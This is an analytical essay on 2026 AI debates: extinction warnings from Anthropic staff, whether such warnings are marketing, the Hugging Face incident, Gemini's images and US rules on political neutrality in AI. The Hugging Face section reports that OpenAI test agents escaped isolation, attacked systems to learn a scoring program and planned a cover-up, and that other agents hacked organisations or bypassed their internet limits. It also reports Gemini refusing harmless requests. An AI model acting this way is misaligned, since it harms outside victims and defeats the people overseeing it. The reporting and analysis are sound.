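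A hash lets the company prove that it had a given report on a given date and has not changed it since. It can't show that the flaw is serious or even real, or how much help the model had. Only people who can run the model on the same program can check whether Mythos found a flaw "without any human intervention", as Anthropic says it did in nearly every case.

Schneier objects that Anthropic says "trust us" when it should release details. Keeping an unpatched flaw secret is normal practice and protects users. Secrecy is harder to justify for ledgers that don't match, or for the lack of a full comparison with other companies' models, because explaining the mismatch or publishing the comparison would not help an attacker.

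The claim that withholding Mythos prevented harm is the hardest to check. The public never had the April version without safeguards, so nobody can observe what criminals would have done with it. The Brown graduates' copy of GPT-2 allowed a rough comparison, because people could use the full-sized model and no flood of fake news followed. The small models that found the FreeBSD flaw don't allow one for Mythos, because nobody has shown that they can build the exploits Anthropic was most worried about.

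## The extinction warnings of September 2026

In September 2026 several people who build AI said publicly that it might kill everyone within a decade. They worked for Anthropic or had just left it, and the company was preparing its first public sale of shares, so critics had good reason to ask whether the warnings helped the sale. But the warnings followed a summer in which AI agents had broken into other companies' computers, which gave the speakers more evidence to cite than the signatories of the 2023 letters had.

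### A resignation and a call to slow down

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is over. He added that this was "not a marketing stunt".

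Coxon feared a future system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. He told CNN that today's models might hack into something and damage infrastructure but were not intelligent enough to cause extinction. He suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for ..." (AI far more capable than people). The computer scientist Cal Newport quotes another Anthropic employee, Samuel Marks, as saying that senior staff were generally more worried than junior staff. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill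 us*, writes that Amodei publicly agreed with an estimate of about 10 percent. O'Connell credits that estimate to Coxon, but other accounts credit it to Hubinger.

Fortune (2026) counted this as at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement over AI safety since 2023. In July, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, had asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. This time, a senior colleague who was staying at the company backed the person who left and gave a numerical estimate of the risk.

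Four days after the resignation, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging his competitors to slow down work on the most advanced models and let outside auditors examine safety incidents (WLRN, 2026, *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*). Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to let independent evaluators work inside the company (ANI, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*). Musk, whose company xAI competes with theirs, posted "Dario is right". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

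A coordinated slowdown tends to favour whoever is ahead. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, reports that Anthropic was ahead for much of 2026, at least in the market for coding tools. The theory of regulatory capture therefore gives a reason to distrust Amodei's proposal. Altman had the opposite interest and agreed anyway, but he gave up little by agreeing, because his only definite commitment was the promise about evaluators.

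### Danger as a reason to invest

Richard Seymour's essay in Jacobin, published eight days after Coxon's posts, accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere and treats their warning as a justification for investment and for racing ahead. He had been blunter on X. Leigh Phillips, in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), quotes him calling the risk "100 percent bullshit" and the warnings "a PR game". Calling a warning a PR game usually implies that it is insincere, which fits poorly with the essay's position. The essay's position is easier to defend.

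Seymour's best evidence is historical. Musk, an early investor in OpenAI, used to say that AI might kill everybody but climate change would not. Such fears were part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had bought. Coxon describes the same reasoning at Anthropic. He says the staff understand the danger but believe nobody else will act responsibly, so "they must do it themselves, despite the risk". Seymour thinks the danger is a fantasy and Coxon resigned over it, but they agree that people inside the companies treat it as a reason to build AI.

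Seymour has less support for the idea that danger attracts money. Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter asked for $5 billion of Anthropic's shares, called the offering one of the best ways to invest in AI applications. The analysts in WLRN's article talked about how fast Anthropic was growing and how soon other businesses would adopt AI. (NPR, which produced the article, discloses that Anthropic supports it financially.) Danger might influence investors without their mentioning it, but that would be hard to disprove.

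Hubinger's statement also doesn't fit the sales pitch Seymour describes. That pitch depends on a conscientious company being able to build the dangerous machine safely, and Hubinger said his company had no plan for doing so. Newport took the employees to be admitting that they were building a weapon of mass destruction and probably could not prevent an accident with it.

Seymour also accuses the companies of inflating their achievements. Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026) summarises his example, OpenAI's claim that thousands of its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. OpenAI had built on the work of two mathematicians, nobody had reviewed the result, and the Clay Mathematics Institute still considered the problem unsolved. These were fair reasons in September to be cautious about OpenAI's announcement,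 but they have little bearing on the risk of extinction, because an agent can do harm without being able to solve such a problem.

### A sincere warning that still sells

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, argues that a warning can be both alarmist and an advertisement, "intentional or not". His criticism therefore applies whether or not the speakers mean what they say. Investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI and need to believe that it is extraordinarily powerful. If it can wipe out civilization, he jokes, it can surely deal with your emails.

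Coxon's sincerity therefore can't refute Serazio, but the evidence for it is fairly good. Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had no Anthropic shares that could rise in value (Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*). A commentator at The Daily Wire claims that he clearly joined with the idea of quitting and that news reports left out how briefly he had worked there. Readers should have been told about the short stay, but it doesn't show that he planned to quit, and he had spent much longer at OpenAI.

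Serazio offers no evidence that the warnings had the effect he claims, such as customers or investors who would not have come without them, and his own research counts slightly against him. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency. In the commercials he describes, AI organises a book club or writes a child's fan letter. If fear sold AI to ordinary customers, companies would probably use it in their paid advertising.

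The warnings might still impress investors, and news coverage is free. Jones (2026), writing for the campaign group Pull the Plug in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, says that other companies would pay a high price for a tenth of the attention. Critics also point to the timing. Months before Coxon resigned, The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were issuing alarms while raising record sums. This overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies that issue warnings and raise money all year will often do both in the same month.

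### Insiders as the only experts

Philip Ball, writing in Prospect, finds it odd that one junior researcher's resignation caused a political scramble, and he partly blames journalists. On the BBC programme *Newsnight*, Geoffrey Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable", and the presenter replied only "Wow. Oh my god." Ball quotes Emily Bender, one of the four critics who had answered the pause letter in 2023, on "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She thinks journalists believe people from the industry whether those people promote AI or fear it, and put everyone else in the "sceptics box". Jones also complains that reporters repeated round numbers and seldom asked for evidence.

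The complaint is right about only some of what the insiders said. Insiders know what unreleased systems do in tests, how their companies make decisions and what their colleagues believe. Coxon is a good witness when he says his colleagues are afraid, and an anonymous staff survey could check his claim. But estimating the chance of extinction also requires judging how governments would respond, whether an AI system could obtain and use a biological weapon, and how well anyone can forecast an unprecedented event. Training language models doesn't give anyone special knowledge of these things.

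Critics published replies in Jacobin, Fortune and Prospect within weeks, but these were mostly opinion pieces, while CNN, Fox and the Wall Street Journal interviewed Coxon as news. This difference is close to what Bender means. Someone could test her claim by counting whom reporters quoted on the probability of extinction and how often reporters asked those people for their reasons.

Ball goes further and says that the real counter-argument is about framing, not probabilities. A different framing would bring in harms that the industry may prefer not to discuss, but it could not show that extinction is unlikely. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the fear of extinction from AI predates OpenAI and Anthropic by decades, according to the record on openparliament.ca. He granted that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. His account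 refutes the claim that extinction talk began as corporate publicity, though a company can still use an old idea for publicity.

### What the companies lost and gained

Big Technology replied that such warnings would be "a massive failure" as marketing because they invite pauses and hearings. Noah Smith makes a similar point in his newsletter Noahpinion, amazed that companies would tell the public their product might kill the whole species. This doesn't quite answer the critics, because the warnings could still be intended as marketing even if they failed. But Big Technology also predicted that the alarm might hurt both companies' plans to sell shares, which events could test.

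Both companies had interrupted some of their own work. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). Anthropic wrote that month that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks (Anthropic, 2026, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*). In late September, OpenAI announced a wider pause in training its most capable models after an agent in training bypassed limits on its internet access (Press Trust of India, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits set for it in internal tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests,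 WSJ reports*).

These costs came from what the agents and models did, and the August pauses began before Coxon resigned, so they are not evidence that talking about extinction is expensive. They make it harder to believe that the companies only pretend to worry, because delaying a product costs more than writing an essay. But to avoid lawsuits, even a company with no view on extinction might delay a product it could not control, and California did sue OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face break-in. By the end of that month, OpenAI had released a later model, GPT-6.2.

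The industry's political setbacks are also hard to trace to the warnings. Politico reported on 3 September, five days before Coxon's posts, that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar planned a bill to permanently ban superintelligent AI and temporarily pause advanced research. Technology shares fell after the November elections because investors expected the new Congress to restrain the industry, but data centres had been a major issue in the campaign.

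In *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history*, Collins (2026) reported in October on the company's public filing and quoted a description of investments "that may seem irresponsibly large at first glance". Anthropic went ahead with the sale at $83 a share, above its planned range of $70 to $78. The initial public offering was the largest in history and raised about $93.5 billion, and seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's founders sold more than 23 million of their own shares, worth nearly $2 billion at the offering price.

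Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes the company to investors, contained dozens of pages on risks, including the possibility of people losing control of AI. This is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe, because a prospectus has to list serious risks, and listing them helps protect the company from later lawsuits.

The table compares the two companies in late November, using figures from Anthropic's offering website, the Wall Street Journal article, and a Financial Times report relayed in Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026).

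| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share offering | Trading since 19 November | Postponed from 2026 to the first half of 2027 |
| Valuation | About $1.5 trillion at the offering; investors had first expected $2 trillion | Seeking money at $1.25 trillion; had sought at least $1.4 trillion in September |
| Revenue | $17.0 billion in the third quarter, over 12 times the figure a year earlier | Annual rate of $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier |
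| Operating loss in the latest quarter | $567 million | About $13.5 billion |

Anthropic's staff had issued the loudest warnings, but its offering still broke the record, though at a lower valuation than first expected. Exame attributes the weaker market to worry about whether spending on AI will pay off. Anthropic's shares briefly fell below the offering price but by early December were 45 percent above it.

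OpenAI seems to fit Big Technology's prediction better, but there are other explanations for its troubles. WLRN says that Altman postponed the listing after the Hugging Face break-in. But *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported in June, before the break-in, that he was considering a delay to seek a higher valuation. The Wall Street Journal's sources mainly blame the flat revenue on the poor reception of GPT-6.2.

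The figures do not support Serazio either. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year was already up 1,300 percent from the year before, and only the last three weeks of the third quarter came after Coxon's posts. If fear sold AI in general, OpenAI should have benefited in October and November, but its revenue hardly moved. The warnings may have had a small effect in either direction, hidden by these larger changes.

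### What the agents did at Hugging Face

The evidence that depends least on the speakers' interests is an attack on Hugging Face, which the company announced on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own agents, which it had been testing for hacking ability, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face reported the attack before OpenAI had identified its own part in it, which makes a publicity stunt very unlikely.

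OpenAI brought in outside researchers, including METR, to investigate. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the attack's main purpose was to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* reports that the agents also planned to cover up what they had done.

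METR worked at OpenAI's invitation and must have relied heavily on OpenAI's records, so it was less independent than a court or regulator would be. But OpenAI had little reason to want the incident to look worse than it was.

Seymour objects that the agents did not rebel. As Internazionale summarises his argument, people had connected the agents to tools and loosened safety restrictions to see what they could do, and the agents did what people had set them up to do. OpenAI was testing whether the agents could hack, but it had not asked them to attack Hugging Face, and Phillips says that they had explicit instructions to stay off the web. Even if the agents did not rebel, OpenAI lost control of them.

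Other cases soon came to light. The Nation reports that Anthropic disclosed four in which its agents had hacked other organisations, and Meta disclosed one. Researchers said that OpenAI's agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a widely used store of shared code, and tried to steal login details there. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had reached the site but called their actions "benign". Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases without knowing how many similar tests ended harmlessly.

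The incidents support the claim that agents from several companies have exceeded their authority, including hundreds of agents in at least one case, and that their makers did not stop them in time. The incidents do not give a numerical chance of extinction. The Nation notes that the agents showed no superhuman intelligence, and the damage was to computer systems. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers behind the outside report, wrote that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was describing how far things had gone, not giving a 50 percent chance of a takeover, and the rest of the way might be much harder. She also feared that future agents would be better at covering their tracks, so people might not get another warning this clear.

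### What a 10 percent chance of extinction means

Hubinger's figure is a degree of belief. He considers human extinction within ten years at least as likely as drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten. Nobody can check this figure against past outcomes, because human extinction has never happened and can happen only once. Researchers can check a weather forecaster's 10 percent chance of rain by seeing whether it rained on about one in ten of the days with that forecast.

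The comparison with the bag works for extinction, unlike the bets philosophers often use to explain degrees of belief. Someone who gives an event a 10 percent chance should be willing to pay up to $1 for a ticket worth $10 if the event happens, but nobody would be left to collect the money after extinction.

Ten years of survival would hardly count against Hubinger. Suppose someone gives equal credit to his 10 percent and to a sceptic's 0.1 percent. If humanity is still alive in 2036, Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives this weight to Hubinger's figure:

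(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.999) ≈ 0.47

The weight falls only from 0.50 to 0.47, because both views predicted that humanity would probably survive.

Failed predictions of doom are also weak evidence, for a similar reason. Phillips lists several, including overpopulation, the Y2K bug and the fear that a particle collider would create black holes. He replies that in the story of the boy who cried wolf, wolves are real. The failed predictions are a good reason to demand evidence for a new one, but each was about a different mechanism.

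People can still give reasons for or against a probability that isn't based on observed frequencies. One way is to break extinction into steps and estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened. The numbers here are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Step | A worried estimate | A sceptical estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI far more capable than people exists within ten years | 60% | 30% |
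| It pursues goals that conflict with human survival | 50% | 20% |
| People fail to stop it | 60% | 30% |
| Everyone dies, rather than some or most people | 55% | 20% |
| All four (the numbers multiplied together) | 9.9% | 0.36% |

Neither person claims to be nearly certain about any step, yet one result is more than 25 times the other. El Louadi's doubts about self-improving AI bear on the first step. The Hugging Face break-in is some reason to raise the estimate for the second, because the agents acted against their instructions. It gives reasons both to raise and to lower the third, because OpenAI failed to contain its agents but the victim noticed the attack within days.

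Breaking the question into steps can also mislead. A long enough list of steps makes almost anything look improbable, and this list leaves out other routes to extinction, such as people using AI to make a biological weapon. Someone who already has an answer in mind can choose numbers that produce it.

Some of the same people have made forecasts that others can check sooner. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. Jack Clark predicted that by the end of 2028 an AI system would, more likely than not, be able to build a better version of itself without help. Whether these forecasts come true would be a reason to take the same people's other estimates more or less seriously, though even successful forecasts would not prove that extinction is likely.

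Altman once put the risk of extinction at about 2 percent, according to Noahpinion, and later changed this to "big enough to take seriously". He gave no time limit, while Hubinger's figure covers ten years and has no upper bound, so the two are not directly comparable. For many decisions the difference also matters less than it seems, because with about eight billion people alive, even a 2 percent chance means an expected 160 million deaths, which would justify very expensive precautions. A critic who wants to dismiss the danger altogether has to defend a figure closer to one in a million, which would mean 8,000 expected deaths.

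## Gemini's images and the US order against "woke AI"

In February 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini generated images of Black Nazi soldiers, and the pictures became the best-known evidence for the charge that "safety" is a pretext for controlling content. Critics said AI companies were building their politics into their products. In July 2025, President Trump responded to this complaint with a rule about which AI models the US government may buy. The rule raised the question of whether officials who demand neutral answers are controlling content themselves.

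### What Google said went wrong

Google added the image generator to Gemini early that February. When users asked for historical scenes, it sometimes drew people of races that would not have been present. Gizmodo (2024) mentions the Nazi soldiers, Black Vikings and an apparent refusal to draw white people. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reports that Google paused the feature after critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke". Musk also accused Google of "racist, anti-civilisational programming", according to Eastern Mirror (2024), and an Indian minister worried that Gemini had broken his country's information technology laws.

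Google's explanation of 23 February, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), describes two faults. Google had tuned the generator to show a range of people, because users worldwide who ask for football players probably don't want players of only one ethnicity, but the tuning failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended, and it refused harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

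Raghavan, a senior vice president, doesn't describe the mechanism in detail, but a simple rule such as "vary the people unless the user specifies them" would produce the first fault. A request for a German soldier in 1943 doesn't mention race, though the date and the uniform imply it. Raghavan writes that when a user does specify race, as in "a white veterinarian with a dog", Gemini should draw exactly that.

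Google immediately stopped Gemini from generating any images of people and promised extensive testing before turning the feature back on. It restored the feature in August 2024 with a newer image model, at first only for paying customers.

### Whether it was a safety measure

Raghavan writes that Google tuned the generator to avoid violent or sexually explicit images and pictures of real people, and to work well for users everywhere. Preventing sexual images of real people is a safety measure by almost any definition. But Raghavan says Google wanted to show a range of people because customers want that, and he doesn't say that it prevents harm. Some researchers would still call it a safety measure, because a generator that draws every doctor as a white man may reinforce prejudice. Google didn't use that argument here, so the historical images are a poor example of a company using the word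 "safety" to hide its politics.

The refusals fit the charge better. They came from caution about sensitive subjects, which is what people usually mean by a chatbot's safety training, and Google said Gemini refused too often. If Gemini refused to draw white people but drew everyone else, its caution was also one-sided.

Google had an obvious interest in calling the pictures an accident, but the pictures support that explanation, since nobody who wants to promote diversity would choose to do it with Black Nazis. Still, someone at Google decided that Gemini should vary people's appearance when a prompt didn't specify it, and that is a decision about values even when it works as intended. Copying the proportions in the training pictures would also be a decision about values, so no setting avoids making one.

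The incident became the standard example partly because anyone could judge a picture of a Black Viking without analysis, whereas showing that a chatbot's essays lean to one side takes many essays and an agreed way to score them. President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, cites a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order doesn't name Gemini. It blames training that put "DEI requirements" ahead of accuracy. DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) is the usual name for policies meant to improve the treatment and representation of disadvantaged groups. Google agrees that its tuning caused the errors but denies that it wanted inaccurate pictures.

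### The "thought control" argument

The Dossier's *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is About Thought Control, Not Runaway Superintelligence* turns complaints like these into a theory of the whole movement. Its argument is roughly as follows.

1. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they said AI threatened humanity, and they promised guardrails against that threat.
2. Nobody can measure those guardrails. What users actually get is a system that moderates content.
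3. The system resists challenges to progressive opinion on subjects such as climate, transgender people and voter identification.
4. People with similar politics wrote its rules, and the public never voted on them.
5. Activists who want to stop AI altogether make control over what AI says look moderate.
6. Under a Democratic president, companies and officials would tighten that control together.

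The article concludes that superintelligence is largely a distraction and that the movement is building "the infrastructure for automated censorship". It grants that some people in the field sincerely fear a runaway machine.

The claim about what users see is partly true. Someone who never asks about nerve agents will never encounter the restrictions on them, but may well get a lecture about a political joke. That makes political restrictions more visible, and it doesn't show that they are the main purpose. Nor is the other work impossible to measure. The UK AI Security Institute measured Claude Mythos's hacking ability, which has nothing to do with anybody's opinions. (That test measured the danger rather than the guardrails, but testers can also measure guardrails by trying to get past them.)

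The article gives no counts to support its claim that chatbots resist conservative views, and tells readers to try it themselves. Its one exact test comes from Musk. The user asks whether the chatbot would misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, if that were the only way to stop a nuclear apocalypse, and demands a one-word answer. According to the article, ChatGPT and Claude lecture the user instead. If so, the answer is absurd and suggests that training has made the models oversensitive about gender. But it is odd evidence against people who fear human extinction, because anyone who thinks preventing catastrophe matters more than almost anything else would want the chatbot to say yes.

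Nobody voted on Anthropic's "constitution", the document of principles it uses to train Claude, or on the rules for Musk's chatbot, Grok. That is an objection to a few companies having so much influence over what people read, and it would apply equally if none of them had ever mentioned safety.

The article gives no example of a company or legislature adopting a content rule because people feared superintelligence, so the claim that activists provide political cover has no support yet. The prediction about a Democratic president may come true, but a Republican president introduced the federal purchasing rules on chatbots' politics.

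### A warning from inside the movement

Some people who worry about catastrophic risk had expected this confusion. They complained that companies filter content mainly to avoid lawsuits and embarrassment, but tell users the filter is for their safety. Such a filter can hide a dangerous ability without removing it. They also feared that people who see swear words blocked in the name of "safety" will stop listening when researchers use the word about human survival. They advised admitting when a filter exists because of legal liability, and using different names for different kinds of work.

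Others in the movement disagreed about how much this mattered. One view was that millions of conservatives and libertarians already thought AI safety meant automated partisan censorship. Another was that the left had the same grievance, since filters also block sex education and gay and transgender subjects. Sceptics replied that some filters are plainly useful, because people had tricked an early chatbot into making violent threats. They also doubted that a few angry posts on social media were strong evidence of public opinion.

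The Dossier's article is an example of the reaction the warning predicted, though one article can't show how common that reaction is. The advice about names is sound even if the reaction is rare, because a company loses very little by saying "we could be sued for this" when that is the reason.

### How far chatbots lean

Researchers have measured chatbots' political slant mainly by asking people to judge the answers or by sending the chatbots pairs of opposite requests and comparing the responses.

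In May 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall published *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*. More than 10,000 Americans judged how 24 models answered 30 political questions. On 18 questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left. People saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, followed by those of Musk's xAI. They saw the least in Google's, a little over a year after the Gemini pictures. When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, people saw less slant.

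An answer can seem slanted because the facts favour one side, so perceived slant doesn't prove the answer is wrong. But Democrats had little reason to exaggerate a left-wing bias, which makes their agreement the most persuasive part of the result.

Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics for *Measuring political bias in Claude*, published that November. For instance, it asked a model to argue for the Republican approach to a problem and then for the Democratic one. It used another AI model to judge whether the two answers were equally helpful.

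| Model | Pairs judged even-handed |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Anthropic chose the topics and used Claude as the judge, which is a reason for caution, though two competitors scored higher than Anthropic's models. All of these models now have successors.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) used about 500 questions on 100 topics and found about 30 percent less bias in GPT-5 than in earlier models. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed political bias. That figure understates how often political answers are biased, because the total includes answers about things like recipes and homework. If one answer in a hundred concerned politics, 0.01 percent of all answers would be 1 percent of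 the political ones.

The two methods measure different things. A model that writes equally good essays for either side may still lean left when a user asks what to think about gun control. So Anthropic's high scores are compatible with the survey's results, which don't show that a conservative would get less help with a speech. Neither method shows why a model leans. The cause could be its training text, the people who rated its answers, or a deliberate decision, and the "thought control" argument holds only if the lean was deliberate.

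### Congress and the safety institutes

On 13 March 2025, Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's parent Alphabet and Microsoft, but not Musk's xAI. Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies* says he asked how far the Biden administration had "coerced or colluded with" them to censor content. Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration* reports that he requested five years of communications about "harmful bias" and "algorithmic discrimination". Engadget calls the requests subpoenas, which are legally binding, but the House Judiciary Committee's *Letters* lists them as letters and uses the word "subpoena" for other requests.

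The search terms were too broad to distinguish an official who warned a company that its hiring software rejected qualified women from one who wanted a chatbot to avoid conservative opinions. Both would have used the same words, so only the documents could show which had happened.

A year later, Jordan reminded ten technology companies, this time including xAI, that existing subpoenas covered their communications with foreign "censors" such as the European Commission. The companies had already handed over thousands of documents, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026). The inquiry covered technology companies in general, so the number of documents is little evidence about chatbots.

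A paper from the Senate Commerce Committee extends the same charge to future AI agencies. It argues that CISA, which Congress created with bipartisan support to protect national security, became an "unaccountable censorship agency" under President Biden, and that new AI agencies could become one too. The comparison gives Congress a reason to write narrow powers into any law that creates such an agency.

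In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and ministers said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the United States renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security".

Both institutes mainly tested models and wrote guidance, and neither had the power to change a chatbot's answers. The British explanation separated the study of severe dangers from arguments about speech, as people inside the movement had recommended. Lutnick's statement repeated the accusation of censorship. Tech Policy Press reports that the Trump administration, in its AI plan, also told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to remove misinformation, DEI and climate change from its guidance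 on managing AI risks.

### The order's two principles

Trump's order tells federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles".

The first, truth-seeking, requires models to be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". They must prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

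The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". The order names only one such dogma, DEI. Developers also must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

Under that exception, a company could sell the government an openly partisan chatbot if it published the instructions that made it partisan. The order directs officials to let suppliers comply by disclosing such instructions.

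Brookings asks what freedom from "ideological dogmas such as DEI" means in practice, since it surely can't require algorithms to discriminate. The question is harder to answer because the order's list of what counts as DEI includes both the distortion of facts about race or sex and the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias. Psychologists study unconscious bias and disagree about how much it affects behaviour. A truthful model would have to describe that research, but a supplier worried about violating the order might train its model to avoid the subject.

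Agencies have since worded the neutrality principle in different ways. The White House budget office's guidance on the order, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), repeats the principle without mentioning DEI. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying, proposed a contract clause that named DEI again, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2026). The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) has a clause forbidding a model to "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default.

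The Energy Department's wording is fairer than the order's. It would apply to a model that disparaged DEI as well as one that promoted it, and it has no exception for a partisan model whose maker publishes the model's instructions.

### How a supplier shows compliance

Suppliers mostly show that they comply by handing over documents. Vought sets a minimum for every purchase of a language model and lets agencies ask for more. The Energy Department's clause adds continuing duties.

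| Requirement | What the supplier provides |
| --- | --- |
| Minimum for every purchase | A policy on acceptable use; a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores; guides for users; a way to report biased or untruthful answers |
| Extra information an agency may request | Hidden instructions; the types of output that filters block; results and methods of bias tests; changes made to satisfy foreign laws |
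| Energy Department contracts | Bias tests, with summaries on request; a new check every year; advance notice of changes to safety policies or filters that could affect neutrality |

The bias tests include "prompt pairs", the method Anthropic used to check whether a model helps both sides equally. The Energy Department's rule is mainly about default answers, so a supplier would also need to ask the model neutral questions and have people with different political views judge the replies.

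If the department finds a serious breach, it sends the supplier a written notice and sets a period to fix it. A supplier that doesn't fix the breach may lose payment or the contract, and the department can record the failure for agencies considering its later bids. Under Trump's order, a supplier whose contract ends for this reason also pays the cost of removing its system. The General Services Administration's March draft also included removal costs. After industry objected, a revised draft in June capped these costs and protected trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

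The rules have large gaps. They exempt national security systems, although Vought encourages agencies to apply them there where practicable. The Energy Department has so far excluded the contracts for running its national laboratories. Agencies have to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". The budget office's guidance expires in December 2027 unless its director extends it.

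*White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) objects that suppliers in effect grade themselves. The guidance relies on their own test scores and doesn't ask for independent evaluation, and complaints about biased answers may go only to the supplier. Tests by an outside body would answer this objection. They would also protect suppliers, because an official couldn't simply declare an unwelcome answer biased.

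Hickok's best evidence is that agencies continued to expand their use of Grok even though it had produced claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and repeated talking points of Holocaust deniers. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had told senators that the consequences of selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". Hickok's organisation had joined a coalition that asked the government to act against Grok, so she isn't a neutral observer. But her test is a good one, because a neutrality rule that officials enforce only against models that lean left is a political preference. The contract that supplies Grok to civilian agencies dates from September 2025, before the guidance, so how officials handle its renewal will be more informative than their inaction so far.

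### Whether a demand for neutrality is control

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech group, argues that officials who press AI developers to change their products' answers are censoring speech. FIRE's *Why we shouldn't let the government hit mute on AI speech* uses the example of Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general. In July 2025, after ChatGPT ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism, Bailey threatened to investigate OpenAI for misleading consumers. He considered the ranking objectively wrong, citing the US embassy's move to Jerusalem.

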